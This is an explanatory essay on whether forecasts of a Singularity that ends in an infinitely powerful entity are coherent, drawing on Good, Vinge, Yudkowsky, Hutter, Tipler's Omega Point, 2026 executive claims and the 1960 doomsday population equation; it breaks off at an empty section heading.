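# The Singularity as an infinitely powerful entity: whether the forecast is coherent, and how it differs from milder versions

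## What does "the Singularity" mean, and which version involves infinity?

The technological singularity, usually called "the Singularity", is a hypothetical time at which technological progress becomes so fast that it changes the world beyond recognition. In most accounts, this happens because artificial intelligence (AI) reaches human ability, passes it, and begins to design its own successors. Writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and the most extreme descriptions end in a machine of infinite intelligence or power. Whether that forecast is coherent is a separate question from how much the answer matters to people who expect something large but finite.

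The word "singularity" makes it easy to confuse the infinite version with the milder ones, because in mathematics and physics a singularity often involves infinity. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* quotes dictionary senses that include a point where a measured variable reaches an infinite value and a region of spacetime where matter has infinite density, as in a black hole. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, blamed the word for leading people to assume that the forecast needs a mathematical singularity and then to ignore it as unphysical. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have mostly dropped the term, according to the introductory site AISafety.info, which adds that writers have used it inconsistently.

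### Where the word came from

The earliest well-known use comes from a conversation about accelerating technology, which Ulam (1958) recalled in a tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, the other participant. Ulam wrote that the acceleration seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark isn't about thinking machines or, at least directly, infinity. In complex analysis, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. We don't know whether von Neumann had that meaning in mind or only wanted a strong word, but it fits a breakdown of prediction better than a curve shooting upwards.

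In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. This is an early statement of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Good's argument requires only that each machine can design a better one, by any amount and at any speed, so a series of ever smaller improvements that levels off at some ceiling would also satisfy it.

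Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the two strands. In a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the human brain. He expected progress to speed up once such an intelligence was driving it, and thought this might well produce still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale.

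Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a singularity because our old models of the world fail there, so the term describes a limit on foresight. His essay also mentions "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", but an exponential curve, however steep, has a finite value on every date. Vinge considered superhuman intellect "the essence of the Singularity", so he distinguished his idea from von Neumann's remark, which appears to be about normal progress.

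### Three schools and nine meanings

By the 2000s, several groups were using the word "Singularity" in different senses. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools and gave each a core claim, which most of its members would accept, and a bolder strong claim.

The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is the futurist Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In its strong form, it claims that technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date future inventions with fair precision. Vinge's event horizon school holds that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future stranger than most science fiction. In its strong form, it claims that this future is absolutely unpredictable, just as you couldn't predict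 the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing at its level. The third school, that of Good and Yudkowsky, is the intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop.

None of the core or strong claims involves infinity, and the strong claim for the intelligence explosion nearly rules it out. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The process produces minds "orders of magnitude more powerful than human" and does so "before it hits physical limits".

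Yudkowsky also pointed out that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099 means predicting past the event horizon and assuming that progress will keep its old pace after smarter minds take over the research. Much writing on the Singularity combines the strong claims anyway, and Yudkowsky called the result "Singularity paste".

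Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made a longer list of nine meanings, in which the three schools reappear as the major groupings. Some of the others are quite far from anything in Good or Vinge. One is a "complexity disaster", in which an increasingly interconnected world gains efficiency but loses stability until it reaches a crisis. Another is the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, when technological growth begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of an explosion.

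Infinity appears in the ninth meaning alone. Sandberg called it "infinite progress" and defined it as a rate of progress, in some domain, that goes to infinity in finite time. Beside it stands the comment that few people, if any, find this plausible, with a footnote for one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler. (Strictly, a rate can become infinite for an instant while the total stays finite, so even this meaning falls a little short of an infinite machine.)

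### An explosion or a singularity

The most precise definitions come from the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) reserved "singularity" for an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid increase of intelligence far beyond the human level, while an *intelligence singularity* is infinite intelligence in finite time. Similarly, a *speed explosion* is a rapid increase in computational resources, and a *speed singularity* is an infinite increase.

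A forecast of unlimited speed is different from a forecast of unlimited intelligence. Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. If that is right, unlimited computing speed would not by itself produce unlimited intelligence, and anyone who predicts it needs a separate argument.

Hutter's paper introduces the technological singularity as infinite progress in finite time, the reading that Sandberg thought almost nobody accepted. But Hutter also writes that the laws of physics will likely prevent a singularity "in the strict mathematical sense", so the two differ more over vocabulary than over the future. On Hutter's account, today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into *computronium*, matter arranged as the best computer that physics allows, would transform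 the world enough to count as "a reasonable approximation to a true singularity". If engineering difficulties stop the process well before that, the outcome might look more like the economic speed-ups that came with farming and industry, or something even less spectacular.

These definitions suggest a ranking, with the infinite version, also called the "true" or strict Singularity, at the top and three milder versions below it.

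| Version | What it forecasts | A statement of it |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite version | Some entity's intelligence or power becomes infinite | Hutter's "intelligence singularity" |
| Near the physical limits | Machine intelligence climbs until it approaches the ceiling that physics sets | Hutter's planet of computronium |
| Finite explosion | AI improving AI raises machine intelligence by orders of magnitude, wherever the rise then stops | Good's argument; Yudkowsky's strong claim |
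| Superhuman AI without runaway growth | Machines pass the human level, but progress does not feed on itself | Sandberg's "linear takeover" |

The middle two versions have no sharp boundary between them, since an explosion might stop anywhere from a modest multiple of human ability to the limit set by physics. Finite explosions also differ in how they grow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes growth that heads toward a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve would become infinite, from growth that is faster than exponential but has no such asymptote.

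The mildest version is the easiest to overlook because the word "Singularity" suggests acceleration and this version has none. In Sandberg's model, which formalises a sketch of Yudkowsky's, human intelligence stays constant at some level *X* while machine intelligence grows along a straight line, *Y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*. The machines overtake people at *t* = (*X* − *a*)/*b* and keep improving at the same rate. People may still experience this as a sudden jump. They are poor at noticing differences in intelligence between minds far below their own but very good at noticing them near the human level, so a machine that improved steadily for decades would seem to make no progress for a long time and then pass quickly through the narrow human range. Such machines could make the world very strange even without an intelligence explosion.

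### What "entity" and "powerful" add

Predicting an "infinitely powerful entity" is a stronger claim than predicting infinite intelligence. It also assumes that the intelligence belongs to a single agent and that the agent can turn what it knows into control over the world, neither of which follows from a growth curve.

Sandberg noted that a singularity might be local, where one entity or a small group takes off, or global, where the whole economy develops broadly. In the global case, the quantity that grows may be world output or the stock of knowledge, which no single agent owns. Hutter, too, assumed a society of interacting software agents throughout. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay from Google DeepMind's institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, may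 arrive through societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model. A single dominant machine is still possible, but anyone who forecasts one also needs to explain why the gains would collect in one place.

Hutter's paper distinguishes two kinds of intelligence explosion. In an *inward* explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an increasingly efficient computer until it is computronium, matter that computes as efficiently as possible. People outside soon can't follow what happens in it, and to them it might resemble a black hole watched from a safe distance. In an *outward* explosion, the computers don't improve but take up more and more matter, so people outside must compete for resources with something more intelligent than they are. Hutter thought only the outward explosion threatens them. A machine could therefore, in principle, become vastly more intelligent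 without gaining more power over the outside world.

Practical obstacles also separate the two. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, expects AI to bring large advances in biology and medicine, but he conceded in December 2026 that experts disagree widely about how much it can speed up a field where experiments are slow and data is scarce (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

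### "We are in the Singularity"

During 2026, several heads of AI companies announced that the Singularity had begun, or nearly. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said on the *Moonshots* podcast in January that "we have entered the technological singularity" and likened it to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, past which there is no return (LaPresse, 2026). Electrek (2026) also quoted him as saying "2026 is the year of the Singularity", and noted that he had predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when 2025 passed without it. By the end of January his wording was softer. In a post on X about a social network for AI agents, he wrote, "Just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). He added that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power, which leaves a large but finite amount of room for growth.

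Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, closed the company's developer conference in May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity." In an interview hours later, he said the word "means the era that we're in" (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*). By that definition, the claim that we are at the start of the Singularity can hardly be false.

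Altman's use of the term has changed. In the June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit". In July 2026, Altman said "We're now, like, in the singularity" on the podcast *Relentless*, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X at about the same time, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. On a podcast released on 6 December, Altman stepped back from the July claim and placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders reported. In the same conversation, Altman called for limits on how fast and how far recursive self-improvement may go, and on how intelligent models may become relative to people, which make sense for a quantity that can stop at a finite level.

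Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the fullest definition of the year in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting in Bangkok (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). Clark defined the Singularity as a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so drastically that people find it hard to keep up, and, quoting Vinge, said that it "is here". As evidence, Clark cited AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, AI-designed viruses and drug candidates, and an almost tenfold rise in the code that Anthropic's researchers produce compared with the company's first four years. All of this evidence bears on the milder versions of the Singularity. Clark's colleague Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the name "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The same article,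 published in August, reported that the industry had yet to achieve full recursive self-improvement, since people still chose the research goals and checked the results.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus remarked that nobody even knows what the term means. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the complaint that none of the chief executives had defined it. That is a little unfair to Hassabis, who did offer a definition, though it was too loose to test, and Clark's came later. But the complaint points to a real difficulty with any claim that the Singularity is happening now. The Singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, as Sanders observes, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom The Week also quotes, compared its arrival to gliding over a black hole's event horizon, where everything still seems the same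 to the person falling in.

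## Has anyone forecast an infinitely powerful entity?

The physicist Frank Tipler, Sandberg's one possible exception, forecast an infinite mind and still does. Tipler placed it at the end of the universe, after a collapse that would begin about 10¹⁸ years from now, so it has little to do with the machines AI companies are building. The early Singularity writers mostly did not make such a forecast.

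### Tipler's Omega Point

In *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (1989), Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, argued that if life makes full use of its chance to last forever, the far future must contain a person who is omnipotent, omniscient and omnipresent. He called this person the Omega Point, a term from the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. In his book *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler expanded the theory, declared theology a branch of physics, and predicted that the infinite computer would bring the dead back to life by simulating them. He told the science journalist John Horgan (*Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, 2024) that the idea grew out of a 1979 paper by the physicist Freeman Dyson on how life might survive forever in an ever-expanding universe. Tipler asked the same question about a closed universe, one that stops expanding and falls back into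 a final crunch.

Tipler began by defining life as information processing. Life then lasts forever if it meets three conditions. First, information processing must continue somewhere until the end of time. Second, the total amount of information processed, within a region whose parts can keep communicating, must be infinite. Third, the amount of information stored must grow without bound, because a computer with a fixed memory would eventually repeat itself, and Tipler did not count endless repetition as living forever.

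A collapsing universe has only a finite amount of clock time left. Tipler argued that what matters to a mind is how many thoughts it has, and that infinitely many fit into the time available if thinking speeds up fast enough near the end. Some models of runaway AI use the same arithmetic. Whether thinking can speed up that much depends on energy. Storing a bit of information irreversibly takes a minimum amount of energy proportional to the temperature *T*, so a civilisation that uses power *P* can store infinitely many bits only if the integral ∫(*P*/*T*) d*t*, up to the end of time, is infinite. In a final crunch the temperature goes to infinity, so each bit needs more energy than the last and power has to grow faster than temperature.

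Tipler proposed that the collapse of the universe would supply that power. A universe would almost never shrink at the same rate in every direction, and radiation gets hotter in the directions that shrink faster. The temperature difference can drive an engine, much as the difference between hot steam and cold water does. In the best case for life, the universe collapses along one direction while keeping its size in the other two, and the available energy grows without limit as the universe approaches zero size.

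The next obstacle is communication. In most collapsing universes, light no longer has time to pass between regions, and a mind whose parts cannot communicate is no longer one mind. Tipler borrowed a solution from the American physicist Charles Misner. If the universe shrinks by a factor of about 70 in one direction while keeping its size in the others, light has time to travel all the way round it in that direction. If the universe then does the same in the second and third directions, and repeats the cycle infinitely often, light circles it infinitely often in every direction and all regions stay in contact. In the geometry Tipler used, all histories then end at a single point, the Omega Point.

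Misner had proposed this sequence for the beginning of the universe and dropped it as far too improbable. Tipler added that intelligent life would make it happen. A collapsing universe is chaotic, so life could steer it by exploiting its instabilities, provided that life had already spread throughout it.

Tipler argued that the divine attributes follow from this. Life is omnipresent when it fills the universe. He called it omnipotent once it controls all matter and energy, which it must do to survive. It is omniscient because its stored information becomes infinite and light from every past event reaches the final point. He counted the whole system as a person because it could run programs able to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a human.

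Tipler's forecast is the infinite version in full, with an entity, unlimited power and an argument from physics. But in his mathematics, the Omega Point is not a moment in time. It lies on the boundary of spacetime, which he described as "just 'outside' it". At every moment a clock could show, the computer holds a finite amount of information and its control is incomplete. So even in the one worked-out forecast of an infinite mind, the machine approaches infinity as a limit and is not infinite at any date in the history of the universe.

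### The predictions and how they fared

Tipler always insisted that the theory was physics and that experiments could refute it. In 1994 he listed six testable predictions, two of which are of little practical use. One is that time ends in a single point, and Tipler himself put a question mark after the word "testable" for it. The other is a limit on how fast the number of possible particle states can grow with energy. He set this limit at the square of the energy in 1989 and changed it to the cube in 1994. The remaining four could be compared with measurements. The masses below are in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), the usual unit for heavy particles, and the Hubble constant is the present rate of cosmic expansion.

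| What Tipler predicted | What observers found |
|---|---|
| The universe is closed and will collapse | Its expansion is accelerating |
| Top quark: 185 ± 20 GeV | 180 ± 13 GeV in 1995 |
| Higgs boson: 220 ± 20 GeV | About 125 GeV |
| Hubble constant: at most 45 km/s per megaparsec | About 70 |
| Temperature variations in the cosmic background radiation: below 6 parts in 100,000 | About 5 parts in a million |

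Tipler's prediction of the top quark's mass was an early success. York (1995), a University of Chicago astronomer who reviewed the book, noted that two groups at Fermilab had recently confirmed the value. The measured figures for the quark and the background radiation in the table come from a later mailing-list post, also titled *The Physics of Immortality*, that checked Tipler's predictions against results. However, Tipler acknowledged that indirect evidence already capped the mass at 200 GeV, and that a quark lighter than about 110 GeV would have been detected by September 1992. His prediction covered more than a third of the range in between, which limits how much credit it deserves.

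The Higgs boson matters more, because Tipler calculated its mass together with the top quark's, in effect working from what life would need to survive the end of the universe. Near the end, heat would tear molecules apart, so life would have to move its information into another medium. Tipler suggested waves filling the whole universe. Setting them up would take time, so he proposed that the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, would slow the collapse. A heavier Higgs boson made the scheme more likely to work, so he chose the heaviest one that kept the equations of particle physics stable, along with a matching top quark.

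In December 2011, when the first signs of a particle near 125 GeV appeared, the blogger Steve Landsburg wrote that Tipler's theory was probably wrong, in *This Particular God, at Least, Appears to Be Dead* (The Big Questions, 2011). Landsburg admired Tipler and thought that such a clear failure would be a triumph for science. One of his readers pointed to a 2002 interview in which Tipler had already lowered his estimate of the Higgs mass to 190 GeV. In July 2012, CERN announced the discovery of the particle at about 125 GeV, far below both of Tipler's estimates. Because he was wrong about the Higgs mass, his good result for the top quark looks more like luck.

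By then the theory had a bigger problem. In 1998, two teams observing distant supernovae found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The usual explanation is vacuum energy, which does not thin out as space expands. In *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis*, Ćirković and Bostrom applied this to the idea that intelligence, once it appears, never dies out. Vacuum energy makes up about 70 percent of the universe's energy in their calculation, so the expansion becomes exponential, and everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies eventually passes out of reach. The energy sources still within reach then run down. They concluded that the discovery refuted the idea unless intelligence can escape into another universe.

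The physicist David Deutsch had been Tipler's most distinguished supporter. Tipler's website quotes Deutsch as saying that the theory "deserves to become the prevailing theory of the future of spacetime". By 2011, Deutsch thought observation had ruled it out.

### Tipler's defence

Tipler, in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe*, accepted that the universe's expansion is accelerating but denied that this could last. Black holes slowly evaporate, and according to Stephen Hawking's original calculation, one that evaporates completely destroys the information about what fell into it. That would violate *unitarity*, the rule in quantum mechanics that information about a closed system is never lost. Tipler concluded that the universe must end before any black hole finishes evaporating, so the acceleration must stop and a collapse must follow. He then argued that regions cut off from one another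 near the end would make the collapse violate the second law of thermodynamics, so no such regions can exist. Since chance would almost never produce a universe without them, he concluded that intelligent life must be there to steer it.

In *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007), Tipler added that steering the universe's collapse takes infinitely many separate manipulations, and hence infinite information processing. His 1994 book had mostly explored what follows if life survives, but he now claimed that the known laws of physics require life to survive.

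The first and last steps of this argument are weak. Many physicists think that the information leaks out with the black hole's radiation, in which case unitarity doesn't require the universe to end. The last step is odder, because Tipler's premises lead to a universe that chance would almost never produce, and he inferred that somebody will arrange it, when the natural response is to suspect the premises.

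Other critics objected to the infinity itself. The cosmologist George Ellis called Tipler's book a "masterpiece of pseudoscience" in a review quoted in *The Beginning and the End* (2013). He and his colleague Coule also made a technical objection based on the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. They argued that this limit falls to zero as the universe collapses, so the information in it must vanish when Tipler needs it to become infinite. Tipler replied in *Genesis* that the bound cannot take this form in a collapsing universe whose regions all stay in contact, because it would then violate the second law of thermodynamics at energies where we have every reason to trust that law. His reply is fair as far as it goes, but an opponent could equally conclude that no such universe is possible.

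Even if the universe did collapse, the infinite computation would depend on untested physics. Tipler told Horgan that almost all of it would happen after the universe had become smaller than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, where general relativity is unreliable without a quantum theory of gravity. Given the factor of 70, a universe as wide as the part we can see today would shrink below that length after roughly 34 circuits of light in each direction, with infinitely many still to go. Tipler thinks an existing theory of quantum gravity covers this regime, but few physicists consider the question settled.

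In the same interview he said, "Alas, most of my predictions were wrong," and called the cause the worst mistake of his life. He had known that his theory needed a period of either accelerated expansion or slowed collapse. He placed it in the universe's contracting phase, and so missed the chance to predict the accelerating expansion that astronomers found soon afterwards. He still holds the theory, and still says that future life "will have to diverge in intelligence in order to survive". His current test, which the investor Peter Thiel has funded, looks for an unusual field in the cosmic background radiation. A positive result would provide some evidence about how the universe began, but little about whether it will end in a computer.

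The philosophical critique *Colonising the Galaxies* suggests that the theory's main beauty lies in its promise to satisfy common human desires. That may be unkind, but the theory's predictions about a closed universe, the Higgs boson and the Hubble constant have failed, so it needs some other source of support.

### The early Singularity writers

Among the people who made the Singularity famous, Yudkowsky came closest to forecasting something infinite. His 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* imagined AI researchers whose computers double in speed after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on. Taken literally, this gives unlimited speed after four years. The essay also gave 2021 as the date when computers would overtake the human brain.

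Two years later he was more guarded. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) described a *seed AI*, a program able to rewrite itself, in terms of its intelligence, its computing power, and the efficiency with which it turns that power into intelligence. Its recursive self-improvement continues if each gain in intelligence raises efficiency enough to produce another gain at least as large, and stalls at a bottleneck if the gains shrink too fast. He wrote that a self-sustaining process goes on forever, reaches infinity in finite time, or dies out at a level unimaginably far above the human one, "depending on who you ask". He counted any of these outcomes as a Singularity.

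Other passages in the essay also seem to describe something infinite. Yudkowsky thought "sharp and absolute limits to intelligence" unlikely, since he saw no argument for them. He also wondered whether superintelligences would still need to economise, or would have "an infinite/adequate supply of power". He could use the two words interchangeably because a machine with all the power it can use behaves much like one with infinite power. His own best guess was that a seed AI would get stuck below human level, shoot past it, and then halt at a finite level high enough to build new technology very quickly.

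His rejection of "Singularity-worship" comes in an argument about programming. An AI with human-level understanding and a computer's speed, he wrote, would far outdo human programmers, much as the chess champion Garry Kasparov would play far better if he could examine a million moves in an instant. He added that his point was to show how powerful human intelligence becomes when an AI has it, and that he was not advocating worship or the view that the Singularity is unknowable. He made this disclaimer in passing, and the essay ends by calling the Singularity beyond our comprehension, but that is a much weaker claim than calling it infinite. By 2007, he expected the intelligence explosion to run into physical limits.

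Vinge and Kurzweil both addressed infinity directly. In the notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge compared the Singularity to a place in mathematics where some regularity breaks down, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil described technological change as exponential, which means it is finite at any given date.

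In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil, the writer whom the public most associates with the Singularity, argued against models in which knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date. He preferred an equation whose solution is doubly exponential, so that the growth rate itself grows exponentially but the curve never reaches infinity. He said it was hard to explain how we could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing ...". The philosopher Toby Ord quotes the remark in a footnote to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Ord had arrived at the same equation before discovering that Kurzweil had proposed it.

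### "God-like AI"

The language of omnipotence returned to public debate in April 2023, when the British investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". Hogarth thought "AGI" failed to convey how much was at stake. He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. A machine could fit this description with finite intelligence and finite power. Hogarth also raised the idea of confining the most dangerous research to a single secure facility, which would be pointless if the machine had unlimited power.

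The word "god" can describe limited or unlimited power. In his 1998 essay, Yudkowsky called ordinary programmers "gods in toy Universes", because they control everything inside a very small world. Horgan's description of Tipler's universe becoming a computer "with godlike powers" is almost literal, since Tipler derived the divine attributes one by one and meant them as theology. Hogarth's usage is closer to Yudkowsky's than to Tipler's. It describes a gap in power between the machine and us, and that gap could be far short of infinite and still leave people helpless, as most animals already are against people.

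### What the modellers believe

Infinity appears in the equations that researchers use to study recursive self-improvement. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published such a model in 1985, Moravec developed it further around 2000, and several recent models borrowed from economics also allow an AI's capability to become infinite on a definite date. These models could easily be mistaken for forecasts of an infinite machine.

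Ord, who works on such models, warned against that reading in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* in August 2026. He was not sure "whether anyone working in this field believes this will actually happen", and wrote that in his experience modellers typically expect their equations to stop matching reality some time before the critical date. He didn't survey anyone, but his impression fits what Vinge and Kurzweil wrote, and Yudkowsky's own best guess. Tipler did believe in the infinity, but he argued for it from cosmology and didn't need a model of AI improving AI. Ord suggested that for the modellers an infinite value can do what singularities often do in physics, which is mark where a theory must break down and something outside it takes over.

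## What does it mean when a growth curve reaches infinity?

Most mathematical models of recursive self-improvement start from a simple rule: the more capable AI systems are, the faster they improve. If *A* is some measure of capability, the usual equation is

*dA*/*dt* = *kAʳ*

The left side is the speed of improvement. The constant *k* scales that speed, and the exponent *r* describes how strongly progress speeds up further progress. In this equation, whether the curve ever reaches infinity depends only on *r*.

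### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

If *r* is 0, the level of capability doesn't affect how fast it grows, and *A* rises in a straight line. If *r* is between 0 and 1, the curve bends upwards but rises more slowly than an exponential.

If *r* is exactly 1, doubling the capability doubles the speed at which it grows, so growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant. With *k* = 0.1 a year, it is about 6.9 years, and a quantity that starts at 1 reaches 10 after about 23 years and 100 after about 46. The quantity eventually exceeds any finite number, but it is finite on every date.

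If *r* is above 1, doubling the capability more than doubles the speed of growth, and growth is hyperbolic. Suppose that *A* starts at 1, with *r* = 2 and *k* = 0.1 a year. The solution is *A* = 10/(10 − *t*), where *t* is the time in years. After five years *A* is only 2, not far above the 1.6 that the exponential would give. It reaches 10 after 9 years, 100 after 9.9 years and 1,000 after 9.99. The first doubling takes five years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. These times add up to ten years, so infinitely many doublings fit into the first decade. The curve therefore has a finite-time singularity at year ten, meaning that *A* has no finite value there.

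The same formula gives −10 for year eleven, but a machine can't have negative capability. The formula stops describing anything at year ten, where it reaches infinity.

### The doomsday equation

*Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, made the best-known forecast of this kind. It predicted that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Mora and Amiot were his students.

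Biologists usually assume that a population's growth rate falls as its numbers rise, because the animals compete for the same food. The population then levels off along an S-shaped curve, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be different because they can form coalitions and act almost like a single player against nature, while animals that can't communicate well have to compete with one another. If larger coalitions do better against nature, the growth rate rises with numbers. The economist Michael Kremer later found a similar pattern over the last million years, with the human population growing at a rate roughly proportional to its size.

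To test the idea, von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to copy one another. The curve that fitted best was

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / *τ*^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *τ* is the number of years left until doomsday. The exponent is so close to 1 that you can almost do the sum in your head, by dividing 179 billion by the years remaining. In the terms of the equation for AI, *r* is about 2.01, so the curve has nearly the same shape as the worked example. The fit put doomsday at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and its typical error was about 7 percent. The authors calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his own day, could have used the formula to date doomsday to within 300 years. Elizabeth I could have done it to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30.

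Here is what the formula gives for the start of four later years, beside the real population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | about 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | about 4.0 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | about 6.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | about 7.8 |

The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), called the predictions remarkably accurate until around 1993, halfway to doomsday. The 1974 row makes this look less impressive, because the world by then had half a billion more people than the formula gave. Yet Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that population growth had already peaked in the 1960s. Real growth was slowing while the formula's growth was speeding up, so the formula caught up with the real population in the early 1990s and then overtook it. The feedback the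 model assumed had therefore broken down within about a decade of the paper, though the formula's totals looked right for another twenty years or more.

The slowdown is easier to see in the doubling times. In *News just in*, a mathematician's account of the forecast, Hart (2026) gives 1805, 1926, 1974 and 2022 as the years when the population reached one, two, four and eight billion. The doublings therefore took 121, 48 and 48 years. On von Foerster's curve, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. The last two took equal time, which is ordinary exponential growth. Even exponential growth is now ending, and Hart cites estimates that the population will peak at 10.3 billion late this century.

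By Shendruk's calculation, the formula's doubling time would have shrunk to five years by 2016 and to six months, less than the length of a pregnancy, by the end of 2025. On 12 November 2026, one day before the formula reaches infinity, it gives a population of about 62 trillion, with roughly two square metres of land per person. An hour before, the population is more than twenty times larger, and each person has a tenth of a square metre. Nearly all of the absurd results fall in the last few years of a curve that covers two thousand years.

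#### Why it failed, and how serious it was

The forecast failed mainly because birth rates fell. "He didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children," said Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). In 1960, women had five children on average, and there were 32 births a year for every thousand people. According to Hart, the figures are now 2.2 children and 16 births.

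Cohen's remark is fair to the equation but less so to the paper, whose last section calls for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that in 1960 this would have meant roughly halving the birth rate and reducing the average family to slightly more than two children. Both reductions have since happened. The researchers had expected the control to be extraordinarily difficult to set up, and discussed measures such as heavy taxes on larger families, but they missed that it could come about largely through families' own choices.

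They were also at least half joking. Cohen pointed out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that with a margin of 5.5 years either way, the fit couldn't single out a day. In the paper, they regret that people sent into space to relieve the crowding could not be allowed to return. They also ran the formula backwards, "deriving some fun" from the results, and found that the human population would have been a single person about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of when the universe began. They knew that the formula failed that far back, and explained that their assumption about communication loses its meaning there.

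Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks the joke had a serious purpose. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* (2026), he replied to a commentary in *Science* that, in his view, had missed the humour. He argued that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to extrapolate from past data about a system that can adapt and regulate itself, and wanted people to act on population growth before a finite planet forced them to. Rocha's account rests partly on memory, and parts of the paper seem serious. Von Foerster and his co-authors had "considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations, and wrote that doomsday could be predicted to within about ten years. But the peoplo-stat makes little sense unless they thought people could avoid the infinity.

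The mood was cheerful when the day arrived. The BBC had telephoned Hart the day before to ask about the end of the world, and she congratulated humanity on surviving "the infinite population singularity". MacEachern told *Newsweek* that he didn't think the authors had believed in the date, but that its theatricality had made people remember their analysis. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, noted that the worry in many countries is now that people have too few children.

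Four days after the date, in notes for a graduate seminar on forecasting titled *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) compared people who warn that AI will kill everyone with the population forecasters of the 1970s. Recht complained that computers lend such forecasts "illusory objectivity through charts, numbers, and simulations". That is a good warning against trusting a curve because a computer produced it. But birth rates fell for reasons unrelated to AI, so their fall doesn't show when, or at what level, progress in AI will slow down.

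The doomsday equation shows that a hyperbola can describe real growth well for a long time, in this case for most of two thousand years, without its infinity describing anything real. The formula reaches infinity in about 2027, so it had to fail by then, and it failed decades earlier.

### Shrinking the time between doublings

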